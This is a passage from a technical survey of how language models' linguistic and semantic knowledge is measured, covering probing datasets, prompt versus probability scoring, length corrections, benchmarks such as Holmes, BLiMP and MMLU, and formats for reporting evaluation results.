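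Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the memorisable items from the dataset and measured scores on the rest. The table gives results for BERT and a random version of it, both probed with a small neural network. The scores for all items are calculated from the percentage drops they report.

| Dataset | Memorisable items | All items: BERT / random | Remaining items: BERT / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (CoNLL) | 87% | 96.9 / 85.0 | 86.6 / 57.3 |
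| Names (OntoNotes) | 71% | 89.3 / 59.7 | 84.6 / 38.5 |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 32% | 84.6 / 59.8 | 80.3 / 51.1 |
| Noun relations (SemEval) | 3% | 65.5 / 26.1 | 65.0 / 26.0 |

The random models lost more than the pretrained ones did on 11 of the 17 datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra think this is the main reason earlier studies found that pretrained and random models scored alike, and they doubt that large datasets need measures such as code length.

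Their figures only partly support this, since the random models were already well behind before the removal. Ray Choudhury and Kalra also appear to have randomised the whole model, while Voita and Titov's copy of ELMo kept its trained word vectors, so the studies' results differ because of the baseline as well as the repeated words. Removing repeated words doesn't always produce a gap between trained and random models. On a difficult set of pronouns, a linear probe scored 48.4% with BERT and 49.7% with the random version.

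The items left after filtering include words that had several labels in training, such as "Google" for both the company and the search engine. They aren't a neutral sample of the full dataset, so scores on a filtered set can't be compared with published scores on the full one.

### One set of sentences, three theories of roles

Linguists disagree about how to label who did what to whom in a sentence. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, probed multilingual BERT on the same English sentences labelled under three schemes. PropBank uses a few numbered roles, VerbNet uses general roles such as "Agent", and FrameNet defines roles for each type of situation. Kuznetsov's doctoral thesis, *The Role of Linguistics in Probing Task Design* (2021), extends the study and adds scores for an untrained model.

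| Scheme | Roles in "Mary bought a car" | English labels | Multilingual BERT | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | A0, A1 | 5 | 96% | 67% |
| VerbNet | Agent, Theme | 23 | 94% | 47% |
| FrameNet | Buyer, Goods | 189 | 92% | 18% |

BERT's raw accuracy is highest on PropBank, but its gain over the untrained model is largest on FrameNet, at 74 points compared with 29 on PropBank. A study that used only one annotation scheme could make BERT's knowledge of semantic roles look modest or impressive, depending on the scheme.

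The scheme also affected which layers the probe used. The probe learned a weighted average of the layers, with separate weights for the verb and for the participant. For participants, it relied mostly on the layers that it used for grammatical relations, whatever the scheme. For verbs, it used those same layers with PropBank, but with VerbNet and FrameNet it used lower layers, which carry information about individual words. This makes sense because choosing "Buyer" requires knowing that the verb is about commerce, while A0 means roughly the same for most verbs.

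Two datasets can differ in this way even when they share a name. In German, the PropBank probe behaved like the VerbNet and FrameNet probes. The German PropBank labels were converted from FrameNet annotations, so their argument numbers depend on the type of situation. For instance, the thing criticised and the thing welcomed are both A3, while the thing defended is A1.

Kuznetsov also kept the scheme and changed the texts. Four English collections, including web pages, literature and parliamentary debates, gave much the same layer pattern for parts of speech and grammatical relations, though the smaller collections gave flatter weights. The similar patterns suggest that the labels matter more than the choice of texts, but both tasks are easy (the probes scored at least 92%) and neither is about meaning.

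### Moral distinctions 4,000 training steps apart

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, applied one kind of linear probe to four datasets and 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small decoder, saved every 1,000 steps early in training. In one of the two moral datasets, paired sentences differ by one morally loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In the other, the moral difference depends on context, as with lying to parents to protect a brother or lying to humiliate him.

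| Dataset | Accuracy from words alone | Step at which the probe reaches 70% | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, one loaded word | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral, in context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammar | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

A study that used only the first dataset might have reported that the model represents morality by step 1,000. The order of the four datasets follows how well a classifier can separate their sentences by words alone, so the timing may reflect vocabulary more than morality. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this.

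The figure of 4,000 steps isn't very robust. Accuracy on the second moral dataset reached the 70% threshold at step 4,000 or step 7,000, depending on how the pairs were split into training and test sets. Its average accuracy had not reached 80% by step 36,000. The two datasets also test slightly different distinctions, the first between morally loaded and neutral sentences and the second between good and bad conduct.

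### Small test sets made larger

Ettinger's tests in *What BERT is not* (2019), described earlier, take their sentences from psycholinguistic experiments. Such sets are small, and Ettinger urged caution about the conclusions. The simpler negation test has 18 pairs of sentences, so each pair accounts for 5.6 percentage points of the score.

*Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (2023) used GPT-3 to extend the negation and role tests to 750 pairs each. Across 22 models, scores were 20% to 57% lower than on the original tests. BERT and the related ALBERT showed more sensitivity to negation on the larger set than on the original.

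The dataset's larger size alone is a poor explanation for the lower scores. Extra items make an estimate steadier, but there is no reason to expect them to shift many models' scores in the same direction. The new items were probably harder, or different in some other way. Psycholinguists wrote the old ones around familiar examples like robins, and a language model wrote the new ones, so the experiment changed both the number of items and how they were written.

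Enlarging a set doesn't always change the result. *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) expanded sets that had at most 25 items per condition and reports consistent results. The items describe people doing a task with a usual or unusual tool, or in a usual or unusual place. For the usual places, the paper kept only verb-location pairs that people had rated at least 5.5 out of 7 for typicality. Matching the new items to the old ones in this way makes the expansion a better test of whether the small sets were misleading.

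### Test items in the training text

Test items may also have appeared in a model's training data. The standard check is to search for any run of 13 words, called a 13-gram, that occurs in both the test and the training text. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic items shared a 13-gram with the training data because both came from the same source. Removing those items changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points depending on the model, which is enough to change the models' ranking.

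*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found far less overlap. In nine of its twelve test sets, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched. Removing the 163 matching items from one comparison changed one training method's advantage from 2.05 to 2.10 points. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) likewise reports no measurable effect from removing flagged documents before training, but warns that the check can miss translated test items, which can still inflate scores.

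The 13-gram check doesn't suit many tests of meaning. "A robin is a bird" has only five words, so it can't share a 13-gram with anything. The effect of overlap also depends on the measurement. Training on that sentence directly raises the probability the model assigns to it. A probe gains less, because the sentence usually appears in the training text without the label that the probe has to predict. Shaier and colleagues avoided the problem in their new biomedical datasets by using only abstracts that appeared after the newest biomedical model they tested.

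### When agreement between datasets counts

A result that holds across several datasets is more convincing than a result from one, provided the datasets have different flaws. Suppose each of two datasets has a flaw that puts the wrong model ahead 30% of the time. Both would mislead 9% of the time if the flaws were unrelated, but 30% of the time if they shared the same flaw. Most edge-probing datasets share the flaw of containing many repeated words, so the finding that random models do well across them is weak evidence.

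The biomedical results from Shaier and colleagues are a better case. PubMedBERT, Bioformer and BioM-ELECTRA, all trained only on biomedical text, ranked first, second and third on both the template datasets and the natural-sentence datasets. Since templates and natural sentences have different weaknesses, the agreement makes it more likely that these models encode more biomedical knowledge. The three may still share an advantage on all these datasets, such as a tokenizer that keeps gene names whole, although the scoring method averages over word pieces to reduce this.

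Scores from different datasets aren't interchangeable, even when the model rankings are similar. The same three models lead on every biomedical dataset, but the average accuracy of all 16 models ranges from 0.2% on CTD to 18% on the new sentences about chemicals.

A stricter test is to train a probe on some datasets and score it on another. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of the four sentence patterns in the second moral dataset and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of the distinguishing words with the other three. On the finished model, the probe was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a classifier using only words. In the same test during the model's training, the probe's accuracy passed 70% by step 3,000, earlier than the step 5,000 in the table.

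## Experiments that change how answers are scored

Two teams can test the same model on the same sentences and still get different scores if one compares string probabilities and the other uses metalinguistic prompting, which asks the model about the sentences. There are also several rules for turning the results into a score, so the teams may choose different ones.

### Early comparisons of prompts and probabilities

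In early comparisons, models usually scored lower with prompts than with string probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. For plausibility, they compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the", then used a prompt to ask which of the two words was more likely to come next after the same fragment. String probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The two methods correlated less as the task and prompt became less like plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failure on a metalinguistic prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested.

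Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 billion parameters. Their hardest pairs swap two people, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". String probabilities favoured the plausible sentence in 71% to 82% of these pairs, compared with 95% for human ratings. Two of the models, Falcon and MPT, performed at chance with all four prompts. The third, Mistral, gave very uneven results on the same pairs:

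| Method | Chance | Pretrained Mistral | Instruction-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| String probability | 50% | 82% | 73% |
| Choice between the two sentences | 50% | 63% | 84% |
| Yes or no, after a definition of plausibility | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 50% | 46% | 61% |
| Yes or no, without a definition | 25% | 14% | 46% |

Instruction tuning lowered Mistral's score by 9 points when answers were scored by string probabilities and raised it by 21 points when they were scored with the choice prompt. Two studies of the same model could therefore disagree about whether tuning helps. Tuning did not consistently lower string-probability scores. Falcon's drop from 79% to 74% was not significant, MPT stayed at 71%, and Mistral improved slightly on another set of pairs.

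Results also depend on which part of the sentence the researcher scores. In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues used the sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail", which makes sense if the girl has dressed up as a canary. The probability of "beak" was higher after a sentence about the costume than after an unhelpful one in 90% to 99% of items. For the whole sentence, the figure was only 76% to 84%. Once "beak" has appeared, the models no longer give the yellow tail a low probability, even without the costume sentence.

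### Task demands and larger models

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow an explanation from child psychology. A child who has the ability under study may still fail a test because the question is confusing. Similarly, a model given a metalinguistic prompt has to interpret the question and answer in the right format, as well as tell the two sentences apart. If small models are worse at these extra tasks, the gap between the two methods should shrink as models grow.

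Hu and Frank found this pattern in 13 pretrained models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The evidence was strong for word prediction but only just significant for grammar (p = 0.046). The Pythia and OLMo models stayed near chance on the grammar prompt at every size, so their gap didn't shrink with size. The gap in word prediction also changed as OLMo 7B was trained, because its results from string probabilities levelled off early while its results with the prompt kept improving.

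A prompt can exaggerate the effect of model size. If a small and a large model encode the same amount of information about "bank" but only the large one can follow the prompt, the whole difference between their scores comes from the prompt.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 minimal pairs, mostly about grammar, with eight prompts. String probabilities were more accurate than prompts for models below 70 billion parameters, but less accurate from 70 billion up. Task demands explain why prompts become as accurate as string probabilities, but not why they become more accurate.

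The two methods also tended to fail on different items, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.25 between their answers. If each method got 90% of the items right and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 1% of the items. With a kappa of 0.25, both would be wrong on only about 3%. Two methods with the same accuracy could therefore give quite different lists of the items a model gets right.

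### Seventeen models and the meaning of stress

The largest advantage for prompts so far comes from a test of meaning. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) studied sentences whose truth or suitability depends on which word the speaker stresses. For example, if Mary gave her teacher one book and her friend another, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false.

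Pasternak wrote 282 minimal pairs covering six uses of stress, including sentences with "only", "too" and "usually", and answers to questions. The context determines which sentence is right. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" answers "Who did Phil give a book to?", while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" doesn't. Pasternak marked the stress in eight ways: capitals, HTML underlining, and bold, italic and emphasised text in both HTML and Markdown. Pasternak tested 17 instruction-tuned models on the resulting 2,256 pairs. The models come from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and have 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

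The experiment tested each model in three ways: string probabilities in context, a forced choice between the two sentences, and a yes-or-no question about one sentence at a time. The forced-choice and yes-or-no prompts each had two wordings. String probabilities were more accurate than chance for all 17 models and more accurate than the prompts for the smaller ones. For the larger Gemma 4 models, however, forced choice was the most accurate method by a wide margin. The 31-billion-parameter version reached 95.3% with one wording and 91.7% with the other. The next best result was 91.3% for Qwen3.5 27B, also with forced choice.

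The pairs contain a slight bias, since larger models did a little better than chance even without the context. They did much better with the context, so the bias can't explain the main results.

Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write bold tags or capitals without a reason, so their low probability obscures the effect of meaning. In a forced choice, the marked sentences are part of the input, so the model doesn't have to be likely to write them. Presenting both sentences together also makes it clearer what to compare.

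Both sentences in a pair contain one stressed word, so marking the stress should affect the comparison only if its effect on log probability depends on the word's position. Suppose that, without the marking, the context makes the right sentence's log probability 2 units higher than the wrong one's. If bold type lowers both by 9 units, the right sentence still scores 2 units higher. If it lowers the right sentence's by 9 and the wrong one's by 6, the right sentence scores 1 unit lower.

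To test the explanation, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with ten random ones, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday", and reran all the tests. Models should be even less likely to produce these markers, so results based on string probabilities should worsen more than those based on forced choice.

| Result | Usual markers | Random markers |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose string probabilities beat chance | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
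| Forced choice significantly better than string probability | 5 of 34 cases | 12 of 34 cases |

The 34 cases are the 17 models, each tested with both wordings. Accuracy generally fell, but it fell less for forced choice, even after Pasternak adjusted for the scores in the first experiment. This supports the explanation, though in most cases forced choice still was not significantly more accurate than string probabilities.

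Instruction tuning could also explain part of the advantage of forced choice. Kauf and colleagues found that tuning can make string probabilities a weaker measure, and Pasternak tested no pretrained versions. Running the same pairs on pretrained Gemma 4 models would show how much of the advantage comes from tuning.

### Answer formats and wording

Yes-or-no prompts did worst in Pasternak's study, but such scores also depend on how the researcher counts the answers. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for the good sentence and 0.7 for the bad one. Kauf and colleagues require both answers to be right, at least in their simplest yes-or-no test, so this pair scores 0. Hu and Levy average the accuracy on good and bad sentences, which gives 50%. Pasternak counts a pair as correct if

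log P(Yes | good) + log P(No | bad) > log P(Yes | bad) + log P(No | good)

Here the two sides are log(0.9 × 0.3) and log(0.7 × 0.1), so the pair scores 100%. This rule checks only whether the model's tendency to say yes is stronger for the good sentence, not how strong it is overall. Pretrained Mistral's below-chance score of 14% in the table above probably reflects a preference for one answer, since always saying yes would score 0 under the stricter rule used there. But such a preference can't be the whole problem with the yes-or-no format, because Pasternak's models stayed near chance on the random markers even under the more lenient rule.

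Wording affects results whether a study uses string probabilities or prompts. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) reviews gap-filling tests in which BERT names the category of a noun. In one, making the nouns plural lowered accuracy from 68% to 44%. In another, adding an example sentence to show the intended sense lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Kauf and colleagues, however, got similar results when they replaced "is plausible" in their prompts with "makes sense".

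### Sentences of different lengths

Every extra token multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below 1, so longer sentences tend to have lower string probabilities. Researchers can correct for this in several ways. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) uses the mean log probability per token and a milder correction called PenLP. For a sentence s with n tokens, they are

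MeanLP = log P(s) / n

PenLP = log P(s) / ((5 + n) / 6)^0.8

A third score, SLOR, also adjusts for word frequency. It subtracts the log probability that the sentence would have if each word depended only on its overall frequency:

SLOR = (log P(s) − log P_freq(s)) / n

In an invented example, sentence A has 8 tokens and a log probability of −24, and sentence B has 10 tokens and −26. Their frequency-based log probabilities are −60 and −66.

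| Score | Sentence A | Sentence B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −24 | −26 | A |
| Mean per token | −3.0 | −2.6 | B |
| PenLP | −12.9 | −12.5 | B |
| SLOR | 4.5 | 4.0 | A |

The total log probability favours A because A is shorter. B has the better average, but SLOR gives it less credit because its words are more common. With a PenLP exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.8, A would score higher than B.

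No correction is best for every model. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), SLOR predicted human judgments best for recurrent networks (an older architecture), and PenLP predicted them best for early transformers. The choice may make little difference to how models rank. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), correcting for length improved predictions of human judgments by 0.95% on average and did not change the order of the models.

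Minimal pairs avoid most of the problem. "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny" contain the same words, so all four scores agree. Pairs that differ by a word can still differ in length if the tokenizer splits one of the two words into more pieces. In Pasternak's capitalised sentences, "SENATOR" may need more tokens than "BOOK", and the study compares total scores.

Correcting for length doesn't remove other influences on a string's probability. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats this probability as the combined result of how likely the string's message is and whether the string is grammatical. A test of grammar therefore needs two sentences with nearly the same message, while a test of plausibility needs two equally grammatical sentences with different messages.

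### Scoring sentences with an encoder

An encoder such as BERT doesn't predict a text from left to right, so it doesn't give a probability for the whole string. Researchers use the pseudo-log-likelihood instead. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) calculates it by adding up the log probabilities of the blanked-out tokens. The pseudo-perplexity described earlier averages these same log probabilities.

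As *Transparency at the Source* (2023) points out, a sentence's probability doesn't break down into these terms. Imagine a language whose only texts are 1,000 equally common names, each made of two tokens that occur in no other name. An ideal decoder gives the first token a probability of 1/1,000 and the second a probability of 1, so the name's log probability is −6.9. An ideal encoder can always infer the missing token from the other one, so every name's pseudo-log-likelihood is 0, as if each name were certain.

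When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the visible pieces make a hidden one easier to guess. BERT's tokenizer, for example, splits "glutamate" into four pieces. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that the original score is too high for words outside the model's vocabulary for this reason. Their version, which also hides the later pieces of the same word, performed better. The choice between versions changed results even on BLiMP's closely matched pairs.

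There is no single rule for how much text to mask when scoring an answer. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) scores each task with one mask token and with six, then keeps the better result. The model is therefore scored twice on each task, whereas a decoder scored by string probability is usually scored once.

Researchers can still use pseudo-log-likelihoods to compare two sentences within one encoder. Comparing accuracy between encoders and decoders is riskier because the scoring method changes along with the model. This may explain some of the encoders' lead in Graichen and colleagues' BLiMP regression, if the encoder scores came from pseudo-log-likelihoods, as is usual. A model that works as both an encoder and a decoder would allow a fairer test, since researchers could score it both ways.

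### Do probe scores predict behaviour?

A high probe score would be more useful if it predicted what a model does. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this for syntax on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on which, then checked whether models with better probe scores also did better on BLiMP. For BLiMP, they scored decoders by string probability and the other models by pseudo-log-likelihood.

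None of the probes significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. The reported fit for the best predictor corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 (p = 0.117). With only 32 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate relation remains possible.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked individual sentences, for example whether the probe had linked the subject to its verb in tests of subject-verb agreement. Success on this link matched success on the minimal pair only 40% to 60% of the time, as would be expected if the two were unrelated and the probe found the link in half the sentences.

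Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between words like "herself" and the noun they refer to showed a significant relation. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even this result, because a control probe trained on word similarity instead of syntax predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. They conclude that tests of behaviour remain the gold standard. Their conclusion is about syntax, and nobody seems to have run a comparable study of word meaning across so many models.

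### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

Probes often score far higher than the model's own answers. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight instruction-tuned models 80 questions with prompts that contradict common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe found the answer that follows from the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. They chose the probe's layer using other questions, so the gap doesn't come from picking the layer that scored best on these 80.

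They describe the models as falling back on common sense. But a model that always did so would get every question wrong, and an accuracy of about 50% looks more like guessing or a mixture of strategies.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. Ding and Zhang therefore intervened in one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the direction that separates the two answers erased 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for 30 matched pairs of prompts, so the direction matters for the output. But shifting the vectors along that direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Replacing the whole hidden state with one from a matched common-sense question corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers. This result is weaker evidence, because a state taken from near the end of the network may already contain the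 other question's answer.

*Encoded but Not Decoded* found a similar gap with sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one leaving even though Mary is the nearer name. When Qwen3-14B had to choose a paraphrase, it got 14 of 24 such items right, while a probe got all 24. With "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is the one leaving, the model got 23 of 24. The probe also succeeded on verbs it hadn't seen in training, so it hadn't just memorised that the subject of "promise" is the one who acts. In the smaller models, however, probe scores on the "promise" type depended heavily on the verb.

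The study also reports that, in all seven models, probes score at least as high as a direct readout of the hidden states through the model's output layer, which scores at least as high as behaviour. The scoring makes this order more likely, because the probe score is the maximum over many layers and combinations of token vectors, the readout score is the maximum over layers, and the behaviour score is an average of two tasks.

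The gap between a probe's score and the model's own can widen further if the probe learns from more examples. *Structured but Silent* (2026) classified queries by the capabilities a model would need to answer them. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 94.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% when the model named them. But the model saw only four examples in its prompt, and probes normally learn from many more.

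A model can answer wrongly even when the information needed for the right answer reaches its output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that always gives "no" a score of 0, and gives "yes" a score of −1 when "yes" is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always answers "no", but its score for "yes" reveals the right answer. Pasternak's rule for yes-or-no prompts would give this model full marks on pairs of questions with opposite answers. Scoring Ding and Zhang's matched questions this way might therefore narrow the gap they found without any change to the model or the probe.

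Probes can also miss information that affects the output. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment with function vectors, which researchers extract from a model's activations and add back in to make it perform a task. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, these vectors steered the output even though a probe and two other methods had failed to find the answer. A probe score can therefore overstate or understate what a model can do.

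### One ability or several

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when string probabilities and prompts give conflicting results. Hu and Levy suggest that string probabilities reflect a model's competence, or underlying knowledge, while prompts show its performance in a particular situation. On this view, string probabilities are the more accurate measure, and a poor answer to a prompt often doesn't reflect knowledge the model has. This explanation fits smaller models better than larger ones, because if string probabilities fully captured a model's knowledge, a prompt could at best match them. Both methods could still be imperfect measures of a single underlying ability, since length, word frequency and unusual formatting also affect string probabilities.

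Pasternak suggests instead that the methods test different abilities, roughly comparable to producing and understanding language, in which case neither would be the true measure. Song and colleagues found some support for this. In their study, a model's answers to prompts predicted its own string probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model trained from a different seed. If the answers were based on the model's own string probabilities, they should predict those better than the other model's. But this is a null result, and the correlations were so low (at most 0.25) that a small advantage would be hard to detect.

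Low agreement between prompting and string probabilities could also come from noise. If two wordings of the same prompt agree with each other no better than either agrees with string probabilities, there is little reason to assume that the methods measure two abilities. The case for two abilities is much stronger if the wordings agree closely with each other and both disagree with string probabilities on the same items.

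The choice between these views matters most for closed models, because outsiders often can't get their string probabilities. If a study scores an open model by string probability and a closed one by prompting, either could score higher because of the method alone. It would be safer to prompt both models and use the open model's string probabilities to check how much its score depends on the prompt.

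## Shared benchmarks and reporting rules: what they fix and what they leave open

Researchers could avoid many of the conflicts described so far by running the same test in the same way. For linguistic knowledge, they can do this with the benchmarks Holmes and BLiMP. They can also use several recent reporting formats to record how they got a score. But these benchmarks and formats all leave out something that can change the result of a probing study.

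### Holmes: one procedure for 208 datasets

Waldis and colleagues built Holmes after their count of probing studies showed that the studies shared few models and tasks. It covers 66 phenomena in English, and 67 of its 208 datasets are about semantics. Most of the data comes from existing collections, but every dataset goes through the same procedure.

| Part of the setup | What Holmes fixes |
|---|---|
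| Layer | the last |
| Extraction | average of a word's pieces; average of all tokens for a phrase or sentence |
| Probe | linear |
| Probe training | 20 passes through the data, keeping the best one on separate examples; fixed learning rate and dropout |
| Data split | the original one, or 70% training, 10% development and 20% test |
| Repeats | five seeds for the probe |
| Metric | macro-F1 for labels, Pearson correlation for ratings |
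| Checks | selectivity and description length |

Holmes reports description length as a compression ratio:

compression = bits needed without predictions / bits needed with the probe's predictions

The average is 1.9, so the probes roughly halve the number of bits. Waldis and colleagues measured selectivity only for models with 10 to 200 million parameters to save computation, so the large decoders have no control score.

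Datasets with higher raw scores also tend to have higher compression and selectivity (Kendall correlations of 0.64 and 0.65, on a scale from −1 to 1). Waldis and colleagues take this as a reason to use the raw score as their main measure. But the correlations are calculated across datasets, so they don't show that the three measures would rank two models the same way on one dataset. In ELMo, for example, accuracy and selectivity ranked the two contextual layers in opposite orders.

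Running all of Holmes on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about eight days on one graphics processor, six to encode the texts and two to train the probes. A shorter version, FlashHolmes, leaves out 18 datasets with restrictive licences and trains the probes on 1/32 of the examples, which cuts the computation to about 3%. Waldis and colleagues measured the loss of precision as the largest change in a model's overall rank expected with 95% probability.

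| Share of training examples | Expected change in rank, at most |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.9 places |
| 1/32 (FlashHolmes) | 1.5 places |
| 1/512 | 2.6 places |

A shift of one or two places among 59 models is small, but the overall ranking combines many datasets, whose errors partly cancel out. Results on word sense alone could change more, because a probe with few examples favours representations with simple cues.

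### BLiMP: one rule for scoring sentences

*BLiMP* (2019) introduced 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, which a program generated from templates written by linguists. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so researchers don't have to choose a layer, a probe or training data. This let Graichen and colleagues compare scores from 25 papers. Of the 337 articles in their review, 42 used a benchmark, and 29 of those used BLiMP. Only one used Holmes, which is newer and takes far more computation.

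Even this simple rule has variants. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced Stanford's HELM benchmark suite, compares the average log probability per token instead of the total. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) uses pseudo-log-likelihoods because its models are encoders. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) tests models that produce a sentence together with its grammatical tree, and sums the probabilities of up to 300 candidate trees.

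*BLiMP* reports that alternative metrics gave similar results, so the choice of metric probably matters little when all the models are ordinary decoders. It matters more when comparing encoders with decoders, for the reasons given in the previous section.

BLiMP is also mainly a test of grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises its template sentences for their repetitive structure and implausible meanings. Two BLiMP scores may be comparable and still provide little evidence about word meaning.

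### Why a shared dataset isn't enough

Researchers who share a benchmark's questions but not its scoring method can get different scores for the same model. This happened with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. In 2023, users noticed that LLaMA 65B scored much lower on a public leaderboard than in its developers' paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation software and ran three such programs on the same models.

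| Model | Original code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The original code compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM has the model produce an answer and checks whether it is the right letter, so any other word counts as wrong. The Harness, in the version used at the time, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each with its letter and text. The prompts also differed slightly, for example in whether the word "Choices" came before the options.

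Falcon 40B scores higher than LLaMA 65B with the Harness but well below it with the other two programs. Adding a constant to one program's scores would not reconcile them with another's, because switching from HELM to the Harness lowers LLaMA 65B's score by 14.9 points and raises GPT-NeoX's by 7.7. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes how Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, later responded by using standard prompts and publishing every prompt and prediction.

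Two studies can also name the same dataset but test different items. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran 14 HELM tests on three models. On one test, the old and new runs each had 1,000 examples with matching ID numbers, but none of the examples were the same. A newer version of a data-processing library had ordered the rows differently before the program drew its sample.

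A shared probing test has to specify the exact items and labels, the extraction method, the layer, the probe and its training, the metric and the control. If it doesn't specify one of these, two teams can follow the rules and still get scores that aren't comparable.

### What the reporting formats record

Batzner and colleagues introduce a common file format for evaluation results and a public database that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. They found 31 different formats among the original results. Each record lists who ran the test, which model and software they used, how the model generated its answers, and how to read the metric. An optional second file holds the result for each test item. The database keeps both LLaMA 65B scores, each with the name of the software that produced it.

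The format can't recover information that nobody reported. The service that ran the model is missing or unknown in over 98% of the evaluations. Batzner and colleagues found that, averaged over the 31 source formats, only 23% of the results gave the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a one-page summary of a model's test results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a separate proposal, combines records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and flags missing information. It found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them.

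| Format | What it records about the setup | Where a layer, extraction method, probe or control score could go |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | software, generation settings, metric | no field of their own; free-form "additional details" |
| EvalCards | benchmark, metric, prompting method | no field of their own; developer footnotes |
| Evaluation Cards | settings taken from Every Eval Ever | none among the settings it checks |

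A researcher with a probing result could record the model, dataset, metric and score in Every Eval Ever. The layer and probe type would have to go into free text, which teams might word differently and a program couldn't reliably search. The researcher could enter the control score as a separate result, but no field would link it to the real score. The file for individual items is designed for a model's replies, so the probe's prediction would appear in the place meant for text the model wrote.

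The reproducibility check in Evaluation Cards mainly covers five settings: temperature, a related sampling setting, the maximum length of the answer, the prompt template and whether the model reasons before answering. A probing study that uses fixed sentences has no temperature to report, so it could fail the check even if it is fully documented. A probing study that did list all five settings could pass without reporting which layer it probed.

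These gaps are understandable, since most published evaluations score a model's answers. Batzner and colleagues accept proposals for new fields, and a small set for studies of representations would be enough to fix the gaps.

### A minimal record for "bank"

The following record describes the first section's measurement of "bank" using BERT-Base and the nearest-average method. It includes each field because earlier results show that the field can change a score or its interpretation. Entries with an asterisk are illustrative, and the others come from Loureiro and colleagues' study or follow from its figures.

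| Field | Entry for "bank" | Why it belongs in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-Base, pretrained only; exact release* | The label "BERT APD" once concealed that a model was fine-tuned |
| Items | CoarseWSD-20, 455 test sentences, with a digital fingerprint of each* | The choice of uses may explain scores of 0.566 and 0.706 for the same words |
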